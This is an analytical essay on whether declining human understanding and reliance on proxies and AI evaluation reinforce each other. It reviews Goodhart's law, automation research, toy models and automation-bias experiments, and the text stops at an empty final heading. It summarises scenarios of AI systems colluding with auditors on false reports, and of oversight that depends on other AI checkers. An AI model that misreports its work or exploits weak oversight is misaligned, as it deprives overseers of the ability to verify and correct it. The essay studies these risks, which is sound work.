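# The feedback loop between reliance on proxies and declining human understanding

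## What the loop claims and what would show it to be real

Several writers on AI risk suspect that as people lose their understanding of complicated work, they rely more on metrics and machines to judge it, and that this reliance further erodes their understanding. Suppose a manager oversees storm damage claims at an insurer. She started as a claims handler, and for years she read a sample of files every week and could tell a fair settlement from a stingy one. Then the insurer adds products she never handled, an AI system begins to draft the decisions, and she can no longer follow the files. She switches to a quality score, which a program computes from how fast each file closes and how complete its paperwork is. The score rises, partly because the work has improved and partly because handlers have found that a low offer with perfect paperwork, paid the same day, scores better than a fair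 offer that takes three weeks. She could once have discovered this by reading files for an afternoon. But she has stopped reading them, and after two years she isn't sure she would recognise a fair settlement, so when the regulator asks a question she can't answer, she orders a second score.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of something that matters but is harder to observe. The quality score is a proxy for the fairness of settlements. The manager's *understanding* is her ability to explain how the department works, predict what it will do and notice when a proxy is misleading. *Reliance* is how far her decisions follow the score without independent checking. A manager who looks at the score every morning but still reads the files relies on it very little. *Automated evaluation* means that a program or an AI system, rather than a person, judges the quality of work. *Delegation*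 means handing a task, or the checking of a task, to a machine or another organisation. The insurer delegated drafting when it brought in the AI system, and the manager delegated checking when she adopted the score.

### Two links, and two routes through the second

The hypothesis is that less understanding leads to more reliance on proxies, and that more reliance in turn lowers understanding or hides more of what matters. Either causal claim could be true without the other. If only the first were true, managers who lost touch with the work would buy dashboards, but the dashboards would do no further damage. If only the second were true, relying on proxies would reduce people's understanding, but that loss would not lead them to rely on proxies more.

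The second link can work by two routes. In the practice route, people who hand a task over do it less and see fewer of its details, so they forget what they knew or, if they are new, never learn it. The term *skill erosion* covers both forgetting and never learning. The manager's two years without files are an example of this route. In the proxy route, once people have a reason to raise a score, they find ways to do so without improving the work, and the score stops tracking its target. The low offer with perfect paperwork is an example.

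Social scientists described the proxy route long before the current worries about AI. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, argued in the context of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law therefore predicts that a manager who relies on a score will get worse settlements as well as a bad score, while Goodhart's law predicts only the bad score.

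Before anyone cared about the score, careful handlers produced both tidy paperwork and fair settlements, so tidy paperwork was decent evidence of fairness. A handler who wants only the score can produce the paperwork without making the settlements fair. Neither law gives a rate at which proxies become unreliable, though, and some stay reliable under pressure. This happens when the easiest way to raise the score is to do the work properly.

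The practice route weakens the manager's abilities, while the proxy route leaves them intact but reduces the information she receives. A manager on the proxy route who still has good judgement may notice that the scores no longer match the angry letters, drop the score and go back to the files, which would reduce her reliance on proxies. The proxy route feeds back into more reliance only if she fails to notice the mismatch, or notices it and responds with another score.

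### Where the idea comes from

*Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian of science Theodore Porter, is the best-known history of why institutions turn to numbers, and its explanation differs from the first link. In *Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter wrote that tacit knowledge works best within tightly knit groups, while explicit, impersonal methods suit audiences far outside them. *Book review* (2024), a blog post on *Trust in Numbers*, stresses that in most of Porter's cases a profession adopted explicit rules because outsiders distrusted it and it lacked the political power to resist, and that some professions with more power pushed back. The professionals who adopted rules still understood their own work. By this account, the claims manager might adopt the score even if she could still judge every file, because the regulator wants something it can inspect.

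In *Trust in numbers*, a later essay for IAI, Porter described a mode of calculation that, "once put in place, could not be turned back". This ratchet explains why reliance persists, but it does not imply that reliance erodes understanding and so produces more reliance. Porter supports a claim similar to the loop's first link, but he attributes reliance mainly to distance and distrust.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on process plants with examples from the flight deck, is the classic source for the practice route. Designers automate the normal running of a plant and leave the operator to monitor it and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, and knowledge of the process, which in Bainbridge's account develops only through use and feedback. The first people to monitor an automated plant used to run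 it by hand, and they rely on skills that their successors will never acquire. Monitoring is also hard to sustain. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, and operators who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When the computer makes decisions faster than a person could, and based on more variables, the operator can judge only whether those decisions look "acceptable".

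Bainbridge also saw that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for a developing fault, so that the readings stay normal until the fault is out of hand. A reading that a controller holds steady no longer provides information about the plant. This is close to Goodhart's point, except that nobody is gaming the reading.

Bainbridge's paper describes the second link in detail but does not describe a closed loop. It attributes the push to automate to designers who think operators are unreliable, and does not claim that deskilled operators then ask for more automation. One anecdote hints indirectly at the first link. Operators at one plant switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present, which suggests that people who still have a skill resist handing it over. But this is only one plant, and Bainbridge tells the story to show how much skill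 matters to the people who have it.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), connected proxies with lost understanding in two stories about the future. In *What failure looks like* (2019), machine learning makes measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, far easier to pursue than goals like actually preventing crime. For a while people notice the gap and repair the proxies. Then the repairs become too hard for human reasoning, and people leave them to more trial and error against another measurable target. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) begins with the first link, as factory designs, investments and war plans become too complicated to assess and people judge them by results instead. A factory colludes with its auditors on a quarterly report that matches no revenue. People respond by auditing the auditors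 and adding cameras, and by the end nobody can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another machine-learning system. These two stories contain both links and come closest to the loop among the earlier texts. But understanding declines in them mostly because the automated economy is fast and complex, and people might lose track of such an economy whether or not they trusted scores. They are also stories rather than findings. Christiano put the second at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations for each of how hard alignment is, how well society copes and how badly things end.

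*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) does describe a closed loop, but it concerns investment in human ability. In "anticipatory disinvestment", firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in human ability at that task, which makes the takeover more likely and more necessary. This can start before anyone has lost a skill. The paper's larger argument concerns loops of influence, in which companies that profit from replacing people spend the money on shaping regulation and opinion, and so gain more room to replace people. Proxies and understanding are minor parts of the argument. An economy may thrive by traditional metrics while it drifts away from what people need, and officials who review AI decisions may have to depend on more AI to do the reviewing. The paper doesn't connect these two points into a loop between proxies and understanding.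 It also offers a rival explanation, since it expects firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that don't.

Sarma (2026) describes a version of the loop that includes metrics in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, a paper that mainly argues on philosophical grounds that norms cannot govern today's language models. Sarma claims there is a self-reinforcing "Convergence Crisis" in which professionals who must verify AI output under pressure from metrics end up only checking criteria, so the one party able to answer for the work disappears. The paper opens with two legal cases, one over a brief full of invented citations and one over an insurer's alleged use of an algorithm to deny care. Both cases concern trust in a machine, but neither shows anyone's judgement getting worse.

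The most explicit recent statement is a preprint of March 2026 that has not gone through peer review. Eliav (2026), in *The Cognitive Divergence*, names a "Delegation Feedback Loop" and gives it four steps:

1. As AI systems become more capable and easier to use, people hand over smaller and smaller tasks.
2. They could have done those tasks themselves, so they lose the practice.
3. Lost practice weakens attention, writing skill and working memory.
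4. Weaker abilities make it sensible to hand over still more.

(Eliav defines the "delegation threshold" as the level of difficulty below which people delegate, and on that definition a falling threshold would mean less delegation. The intended sense must be the smallest task that people bother to hand over, which Eliav thinks fell from essays to two-sentence emails in 30 months.)

Eliav acknowledges that no longitudinal study has tested the complete loop, and that none has measured the same people's abilities over several years of AI use. In the preprint, Eliav also considers the objection that such a loop could explain any result, concedes that it "has force", and responds by limiting the claim. For example, people lose no practice by handing over a task that no person could do, and lost capacity can partly recover.

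The evidence has larger gaps than these admissions suggest. The studies that Eliav reviews concern people who delegate small tasks, practise less and do worse without help. The fourth step, where weaker ability causes more delegation, is what would make the process a loop, but the nearest thing to support for it is a conceptual review. The evidence for a decline in attention is also weak. The underlying observations of office workers levelled off at about 47 seconds per screen between 2016 and 2020, and the researcher behind them interprets the plateau as a new equilibrium. Eliav gets a continued fall to 2026 by assuming values for how long people stay with a document and how much of it they reread. The proposed loop also involves only delegation and lost practice, and does not include scores that stop tracking their targets.

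### Four tests

Separate evidence for each link is not evidence that the links form a loop. Four tests distinguish a real loop from patterns that only resemble one.

1. Both links must be causal. Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of dashboards know less about the work. That fits the loop, and it fits equally well a world in which people who know little choose dashboards and come to no harm from them. A convincing study changes one thing and watches the other. It might teach half a group how a system works and see whether they follow its advice less, or take a tool away and see whether its users now do worse than people who never had it.

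2. Both links must operate in the same system. Students who forget how to write a proof because a chatbot writes it, and hospital boards that govern by dashboard, are different people with different problems. The loop needs one group, or one organisation, that loses understanding because it relied on something and then relies more because of the loss. That second turn is the hard part to observe, since it may take years.

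3. If the loop is to run away, the feedback must outweigh whatever restores understanding. *Runaway* here means growth that continues until it meets a limit; weaker feedback settles at a new level, under conditions that mathematical models can state exactly. Training restores understanding, and so do audits, experienced recruits and plain failure. Bainbridge observed that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience in thinking about the plant, and concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. If so, the restoring forces are weakest where the machine goes wrong least often. A loop that settles can still do damage, of course. A manager who ends up reading a tenth of the files she used to read is worse informed, even if the number never falls further.

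4. A common cause must not explain both trends. Growing complexity makes work harder to understand and also makes a score more attractive. Cost pressure can do the same, by cutting the training budget and the hours for reading files together. Either would produce falling understanding alongside rising reliance, with neither feeding the other. The useful cases are those in which reliance changed for some outside reason, such as a new rule or an order from head office, while the work stayed as hard as before. The answer has practical consequences for the claims manager. If the loop is real, retraining her on the files should also reduce her appetite for scores. If complexity drives both, she will sit through the training, still fail to follow the new products, and order the second score anyway.

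## Mathematical models of when the loop runs away and when it settles

A few lines of algebra can show exactly when the claims manager's loss of understanding settles and when it runs away. The model below is an illustration that nobody has fitted to data, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The loop in two equations

Let d be the shortfall in the manager's understanding of her department, from 0 (full understanding) to 1 (none). Let r be her reliance on the score, from 0 (she checks everything herself) to 1 (she checks nothing). Time is divided into periods, such as quarters.

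r = r₀ + a·d

next d = (1 − p)·d + b·r

The parameters have these meanings:

- r₀ is how far she would rely on the score even if she understood everything. A regulator who wants a number to inspect raises r₀.
- a is the strength of the first link, or how much her reliance rises as her understanding falls.
- b is the strength of the second link, or how much understanding a period of full reliance costs her. It lumps the practice route and the proxy route together.
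- p is recovery, the fraction of the shortfall that she makes good in each period by reading files, taking courses or learning from mistakes.

Substituting for r gives a single equation:

next d = (1 − p + a·b)·d + b·r₀

The product a·b is the feedback. If the manager loses a little understanding, her reliance rises by a times that amount, and the extra reliance costs her a·b times that amount in the next period. Recovery works against this at rate p. When a·b is below p, the shortfall stops changing once the loss that arrives every period regardless, b·r₀, equals the net amount she wins back, (p − a·b)·d. So it settles at

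d = b·r₀ / (p − a·b)

When a·b is equal to p or above it, no such level exists, and the shortfall grows until it hits 1.

If p = 0.2, b = 0.2, r₀ = 0.2 and a = 0.5, then a·b is 0.1, half of p, and the shortfall settles at 0.4. It would have settled at 0.2 if her reliance had not responded to her ignorance (a = 0), so the feedback doubles the shortfall. In general, the feedback multiplies the shortfall by p/(p − a·b), though the shortfall cannot exceed 1. A loop with a·b at nine tenths of the threshold p can therefore multiply the shortfall by ten and still settle.

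With p = 0.2, b = 0.3, r₀ = 0.2 and a = 0.8, the feedback is 0.24, slightly more than the recovery of 0.2. Each period the shortfall grows by 4% and then by another 0.06. Starting from full understanding, the manager has a shortfall of 0.06 after one period, 0.12 after two and 0.998 after 13. By the 14th, her understanding is gone and her reliance has risen from 0.2 to 1.

These two managers look much alike in the early periods. The one whose loop settles loses 0.040, then 0.036, then 0.032, while the one whose loop runs away loses 0.060, then 0.062, then 0.065. An observer would have to notice that the second manager's losses are growing, which would be hard to detect with any real measure of understanding.

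Lowering r₀ helps both managers, but it does not change which kind of loop they are in, because that depends only on how a·b compares with p. If the insurer halves r₀ to 0.1, the shortfall that settled at 0.4 settles at 0.2, and the manager who lost everything by the 14th period loses it by the 22nd. Telling managers to rely on the score a bit less therefore delays a runaway loop but does not stop it. Stopping it takes more recovery, less damage from each period of reliance, or a manager who responds to confusion by opening files rather than ordering another score.

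The formula can give a number above 1, in which case understanding disappears even though a·b is below p. If p rises to 0.25 in the runaway case, the formula gives 6, so the manager still loses all her understanding, but in shrinking steps. In this narrow range r₀ does matter, and at r₀ = 0.02 she would settle at 0.6.

The constant recovery rate is also optimistic, because it assumes that somebody is always there to teach. If nobody in a department can judge a file, nobody can run the course. If recovery depends on people who still understand, it equals p·d·(1 − d) instead of p·d. With the values that previously settled at 0.4, understanding now disappears by the 24th period. With r₀ cut to 0.05, the outcome depends on the department's starting shortfall. A shortfall below about 0.36 settles at about 0.14, but above 0.36 it grows until understanding disappears completely. Such a department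 can look stable for years and then collapse when a bad round of retirements pushes its shortfall past that threshold.

### How accurate advice can drain public knowledge

The best-known published model has a tipping point of this kind, but for a whole community instead of one department. It comes from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), an MIT working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In the model, a good decision needs both general and context-specific knowledge. General knowledge is shared, like anatomy and the standard treatments for a disease. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, like a particular patient's symptoms.

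Each person in the model estimates one general quantity, shared by everyone, and one quantity specific to their own case. An estimate counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth. Effort e reduces the person's payoff by e^α/α, where α is greater than 1. People make the effort because it sharpens the estimate of their own case, and as a by-product it adds slightly to what the community knows. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system, while a clear public write-up of the fix would help many other developers but bring the engineer almost no benefit. Because each contribution is so small, nobody considers the public benefit when deciding how hard to work.

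The community's stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision with which it can estimate the general quantity (one divided by the variance). It follows this law of motion:

1 / next X = 1 / (X + λ·E) + Σ²

Here E is total effort, λ is how much public knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods, as new diseases and new financial products make old knowledge outdated. Suppose Σ² is 0.5 and effort adds 1 to a stock of 1. The reciprocal of the next period's stock is then 1/2 + 0.5 = 1, so the stock stays at 1. If effort adds only 0.5, the stock falls to 0.86 in the next period, and it would level off at 0.78 if effort stayed at that level.

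But effort varies, because a person's gain from a bit more of it is proportional to the product of two things. The first is the chance that they are right about the general quantity, which rises with X. The second is the value of extra precision about their own case, which falls as their precision rises. In the model, AI gives advice about individual cases with a fixed accuracy. Accurate advice gives people a lot of precision without effort, so they study less. This is a reasonable choice, since somebody who already has a good answer gains little by working it out again. But less effort shrinks the public stock, which lowers the chance of being right about the general quantity and so reduces the gain from effort further.

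Whether the decline stops before zero depends on α, which describes how burdensome effort is. When the stock X is close to zero, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to X², but people supply effort proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). If α − 1 is below 1/4, that power is greater than 2, so the effort supplied falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks. With α = 1.2, for example, the power is 2.5. When the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to 25% of its previous level and the effort supplied falls to about 18%, so the stock drifts down to zero and stays there. With α = 2, the effort supplied falls only to 71%, and even a tiny stock grows back.

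In economic terms, the same condition is that the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), is above 4. A 10% fall in the return to effort then cuts effort by about a third or more.

When effort is that elastic, the accuracy of the AI system determines which long-run outcomes are possible. At moderate accuracy, a community's stock of knowledge settles at a high level if it starts above a tipping point and falls to zero if it starts below. Greater accuracy lowers the high level and raises the tipping point until, at some critical accuracy, the two meet and disappear. Above that accuracy, knowledge falls to zero wherever it starts, so a small improvement in AI can cause a sudden drop in long-run knowledge. Pooling what people learn across a larger community raises the critical accuracy, but eventually only in proportion to the logarithm of the community's size.

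Below an elasticity of 4 there is no trap, and knowledge settles at a single positive level, as the manager's did at 0.4. But that level falls as advice becomes more accurate, and it approaches zero if accuracy grows without bound.

### How much the collapse owes to its assumptions

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the model's results depend on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues never measure. They expect it to vary widely between fields. Licences, liability and reputation give doctors, lawyers and engineers reasons to keep up their knowledge even when a machine gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about compulsory years of medical training. An elasticity above 4 seems a strong assumption for someone whose licence depends on what they know, and a more reasonable one for a volunteer who answers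 questions on a forum. Staggered rollouts of AI tools could provide a first estimate. Until there is one, the model can't be used to tell whether any real profession is above or below that threshold.

In the original model, low elasticity removes only the trap, and the slow decline towards a lower and lower level remains. Kallel and El Louadi are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that low elasticity leaves no meaningful region of collapse.

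The assumption that I find hardest to accept is one that gets less attention.

Total collapse depends on the assumption that context-specific knowledge has no value by itself. The paper's example is a doctor who can see the symptoms but does not know how the disease works. If knowledge about a case were worth even a little without general knowledge, people would still gain something from effort at X = 0, their effort would add to the public stock, and zero would no longer be a resting point. The community might still end up knowing very little, but not nothing. The assumption is also more plausible for symptoms than for finished advice. An AI system that names the right drug helps the patient even if the doctor has forgotten the pharmacology, and Acemoglu and colleagues expect future systems to choose portfolios and perhaps execute the trades.

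Another objection is that AI can add to general knowledge directly. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures any biologist can use. They extend a simplified law of motion with a term for AI's own contribution, and if that term is large enough, better AI raises the public stock of knowledge. They also think AI may help people produce more public knowledge per hour of effort, for instance by helping a clinician turn a difficult case into a publishable report.

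Acemoglu and colleagues cover part of this ground in three extensions:

- If AI also helps the community pool its knowledge, the stock still vanishes as accuracy grows, provided that the pooling improves slowly enough. The limit on its growth rate is 1/(2(α − 1)).
- If AI generates new general knowledge by itself, as it can in games, algorithm search and formal proof, where a machine can check the answer, zero is no longer a resting point. The lowest possible level becomes positive.
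- If people can partly separate learning about their own case from adding to public knowledge, the trap needs a different elasticity. When public knowledge grows only with the square root of effort, for example, the elasticity has to be above 8.

When the model is extended to include machine-made knowledge, better advice still lowers the stock of knowledge, but only because the machine's contribution is held fixed while the advice improves. In practice, progress in AI would probably increase both the quality of the advice and the machine's contribution. Whether the stock rises or falls would then depend on which grows faster in a given field, and the result may well differ between mathematics, where proofs can be checked, and medicine.

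Kallel and El Louadi also say the model's most distinctive prediction is that AI advice will get worse as public knowledge shrinks. This link comes from their simplified version of the model. In the baseline version by Acemoglu and colleagues, the accuracy of advice is constant. Adding the link would slow the decline in public knowledge, because people in the model study harder when the advice is worse.

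Robbins's blog post *Your LLM needs a grandmother* criticizes how the model represents people. Everybody in it is identical and lives for one period, so they all cut back together when the return to effort falls. Real communities have overlapping generations. Robbins draws on anthropological work about grandmothers, who are past having children and devote their effort to the survival and skills of the young. Senior practitioners who teach, correct and write things down play a similar part, and they don't do it for the private return that AI advice replaces. Even a small number of them would keep producing some public knowledge when novices' effort is close to zero. Mathematically, this is the same as the extension in which AI generates knowledge by itself, so it also removes the resting point at zero.

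The objection holds as long as there are enough senior practitioners to pass on their judgement. They developed it by working through ordinary cases for years, and if novices stop doing that, the next generation of seniors will have less to pass on.

People can also notice when advice has failed them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), one of several recent papers on populations that can either learn for themselves or copy an AI system, reports a result by Collins and colleagues about Rogers' paradox. The paradox is that easy copying need not leave a population better off in the long run. Collins and colleagues found that it holds for copying from AI, but not if people whose copied answer fails go back and learn for themselves. The rate at which they go back is the recovery rate p. This recovery works only for people who can tell that the answer failed, which the claims manager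 could not do.

### When checking costs more than doing

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper on artificial general intelligence by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), gives an account of where experienced checkers come from and why they might run out. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and data accumulate. The cost to verify the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time, experience, and how long mistakes take to show up. They argue that people took up chatbots and image generators early because anyone can judge a short answer or a picture in seconds. Long tasks with distant consequences are harder to judge. A task that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls into what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone".

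The distance between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check is the "measurability gap". It determines the share of the agents' work that somebody can verify, and only this share counts as useful output:

useful measurable work = human hours on such work + verifiable share × agents' work

Suppose the insurer's agents draft 100 settlements a day and its experts can properly check 20, so the verifiable share is 20%. If the agents speed up to 1,000 drafts and the experts can still check only 20, the share drops to 2%. The other 980 settlements go out unchecked each day, though each may have perfect paperwork. Catalini and colleagues argue that unverified agents will use up real resources on output that meets the measurable proxies but isn't what people wanted, so recorded activity rises while its value falls.

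Checking capacity equals experience multiplied by the hours spent checking. An hour from somebody who has seen ten thousand files is worth more than an hour from a new graduate, and the insurer can't make up the difference by hiring more graduates. Experience builds up through routine work, which AI takes over first. In what the paper calls the "Missing Junior Loop", firms automate entry-level tasks, juniors no longer learn on them, and some years later fewer people can check the machines. The paper also describes a "Codifier's Curse", in which today's experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them.

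Catalini and colleagues expect that using one AI system to check another when human checking is scarce will produce false confidence, since the two systems are likely to share blind spots. At the insurer, a second score could agree with the first simply because similar models compute both.

Much of this resembles the loop, and it goes further than Acemoglu and colleagues in explaining how a shortage of understanding could lead to more trust in machines. But the gap widens mainly because automation gets cheaper, and it would widen even if no expert lost any skill. In the example of the 1,000 drafts, the verifiable share fell by nine tenths while the experts' skill stayed the same. The common-cause problem therefore applies here too, since a firm that drifts into unverified work may be responding only to price.

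The model also includes a restoring force. Checking and doing are complements, so as machine work becomes abundant, an hour of expert checking becomes more valuable. Higher pay for checkers should encourage more people to train, but this may not happen in time, because the training takes years and a firm that pays for it can lose the trainee to a competitor. Catalini and colleagues name three other forces that could hold back the drift: tools that make agents' behaviour easier to inspect, simulated practice to replace lost junior work, and AI systems that act cautiously when nobody can oversee them.

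The direct evidence cited for the loss of junior work is a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where firms use AI to replace people. This is evidence about hiring, but it doesn't show whether the industry will be short of competent checkers in ten years, which depends on what the remaining juniors learn.

### When AI can raise ability as well as lower it

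All the feedback described so far reduces understanding, though at different speeds. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) does not assume a direction. It models two abilities, fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill). Each tends to fade by itself, but reasoning helps people acquire knowledge, and knowledge helps them reason. Without AI, fluid intelligence settles at about 88 and crystallised intelligence at about 105 on an IQ-type scale. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the parameters to resemble normal ageing between 20 and 60.

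They settle for the same reason the manager's shortfall did. The product of the two fading rates is 1.89 times the product of the two supports, so recovery from a disturbance outweighs the feedback.

AI can change any of the four rates, in either direction, and more capable AI makes the change larger. The most informative case combines a harm with a benefit. Suppose AI makes reasoning fade faster by some proportion, and also strengthens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge by some proportion, as a good tutor might. If the benefit is smaller than the harm, both abilities decline. If it is between 1 and 1.89 times the harm, knowledge rises and reasoning falls. Above 1.89 times, the extra knowledge supports reasoning so well that both rise. With the harm set at 0.5, the results are as follows:

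| Benefit | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 points | −4.1 points |
| 0.70 | −2.1 points | +3.4 points |
| 1.20 | +2.3 points | +12.2 points |

The middle row matters for any study that tests only what people know, because their scores could go up while their ability to handle an unfamiliar problem goes down.

The model can also run away. If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge strongly enough, the stable level and a tipping point move closer together as AI becomes more capable, then meet and vanish. The same happens in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Close to that point, people recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. With other parameters, the two abilities rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle. Reasoning swings between 8.6 and 42.6 on a scale where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so even its peak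 is almost four standard deviations below average. Scores this low make it hard to treat the cycle as more than a structural possibility, which is how Jolakoski and colleagues present it.

They varied the effects of AI by hand instead of estimating them from data, and they know of no multi-year record from which anyone could estimate them. A model that yields decline, gain or a cycle depending on the settings is not evidence for any of the three. Its use is to identify what to measure, namely whether people who work with AI still reason their way to new knowledge.

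### What a proxy would add

Only Catalini and colleagues include a proxy that can diverge from its target. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the AI advice is noisy but not deceptive, everyone knows how accurate it is, and nobody gains by making it look better than it is. Effort declines, and so does the shared knowledge it produces. Jolakoski and colleagues model only ability, with no variable for how much people choose to use AI. The latter two models therefore concern the practice route, and they would predict the same losses even if every score were perfectly reliable.

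The two-equation model includes reliance on a score, but the score's quality is included only implicitly, in b. A misleading score does less harm to a manager who can see that it is misleading, so the damage from a period of reliance should grow as her understanding shrinks. Suppose b is 0.1 + 0.2·d instead of a constant, with p = 0.2, r₀ = 0.2 and a = 0.5 as in the case that settled. A manager who starts with a shortfall below about 0.87 then settles at 0.23, and one who starts above 0.87 never recovers. The same score therefore does modest harm to a former claims handler but leaves a newcomer permanently dependent on it.

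Every version of this calculation assumes a value for *a*. If managers who understand less do not rely more on scores, *a* is zero and there is no feedback. The loss of understanding is then limited to what externally imposed reliance would cause.

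## Experiments on whether people who understand less rely more on machines and scores

In the two-equation model, *a* is the extra reliance that comes with a loss of understanding. None of the experiments below randomly changes people's understanding and measures the effect on their reliance, so none measures *a* cleanly. Some make the task harder or compare beginners with experts. Several of the newest show people wrong answers from a language model and count how many they accept.

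### Harder pictures

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three online experiments in which about 1,500 people guessed how many people were in a photograph. The crowds ranged from 15 to 5,000, and each easy picture was an enlarged corner of a hard one. After a first guess, participants saw a number that came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people, and then they guessed again. Only the label differed. In the first two experiments the number was always the true count. The outcome was the weight that people gave to the advice:

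weight on advice = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|

Someone who guesses 100, sees 200 and moves to 150 has a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, with 530 people, a hard picture raised the weight people put on the crowd's number by 0.13 and the weight they put on the algorithm's number by 0.04 more than that. This difference was almost the same in the other two experiments. Most of the response to difficulty was therefore a greater willingness to take advice in general, and only about a fifth was specific to the algorithm. A confused claims manager who still has a colleague able to read the files might turn to that colleague just as readily as to a score.

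Each participant saw easy and hard pictures in random order, so the difficulty did cause the extra reliance. But varying the difficulty only indirectly tests whether people who know less rely more on algorithms. When Bogert and colleagues compared participants by skill, those with better first guesses favoured the algorithm over the crowd about as much as everyone else did. They measured skill by accuracy on a single picture, which must be partly luck. Earlier studies also disagree about the effect of difficulty. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that it made no difference to people's preference for algorithms, while Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) found that people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder.

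Difficulty may also make it harder to tell good advice from bad. In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true count. People gave this bad advice 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and about 0.15 less when it came from the algorithm. But the estimated interaction between advice quality and difficulty was −0.146, which is enough to cancel the difference on hard pictures, given how the paper codes its variables. Bogert and colleagues conclude only that people are sensitive to both quality and difficulty. The cancellation is plausible because people can easily see that a picture of 15 people doesn't contain 30, but when a picture contains 3,000, an estimate of 6,000 looks just as believable.

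### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

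| Radiologists | Correct grades, right suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion | Bias towards suggestions that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

The three groups performed almost the same when the suggestions were right. Experience made a difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced readers graded more than half of the images incorrectly. The differences in the last column are moderate to large (the effect size r is 0.46 between the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups, and 0.65 between the inexperienced and very experienced groups).

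The percentages don't measure reliance alone, because every reading came with a suggestion from the machine. An inexperienced reader might have misgraded some of those 12 mammograms even without a suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study, had nine readers each judge 20 brain scans with AI and again without it. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Since the three groups did about equally well alone, the gap between them with AI is hard to attribute to a difference in reading ability. However, each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

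*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to hospitals, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, supports the direction of the effect. It reports that trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. But the radiologists were not randomly assigned their levels of experience. Senior doctors also differ from juniors in confidence and standing, either of which could make them more willing to overrule a machine.

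### When it makes sense to follow the machine

People who know less may be right to rely more on machines. If a person working alone is right with probability *h*, a machine is right with probability *m*, and she cannot tell when the machine is wrong, she does best by always following it when *m* is greater than *h*. As *h* falls, following the machine becomes the better policy for more people, so a group of sensible people would also show a positive *a*. Understanding helps her by raising *h* and by letting her pick out the cases the machine gets wrong.

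In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Participants saw labels from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tutors made errors 66.0% of the time and the panel members 74.4%. When it was right, the tutors made errors 19.5% of the time and the panel members 13.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as over-reliance by novices and under-reliance by experts.

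But these rates include errors that people would have made anyway. Without an AI label, the tutors got 51.6% of the first kind of item wrong and the others got 53.6% wrong. An AI label alone raised these error rates by 14 points for the tutors and 22 for the others. The tutors therefore resisted wrong labels better, though by less than the raw error rates might suggest.

The tutors' resistance also caused more errors than it prevented. In every 20 judgements with bare labels, they made about 0.4 fewer errors than the others where the label was wrong and about 1.2 more where it was right. Neither group reached the 80% they would have scored by copying every label. By the rule above, both groups relied on the machine too little.

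Without AI, the tutors were no better at the task than the panel. They were right 69.6% of the time and the panel 71.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment therefore compares people with and without professional training, and provides little evidence about people who understood more or less. The tutors may simply have felt more entitled to disagree.

### Accepting a language model's wrong answers

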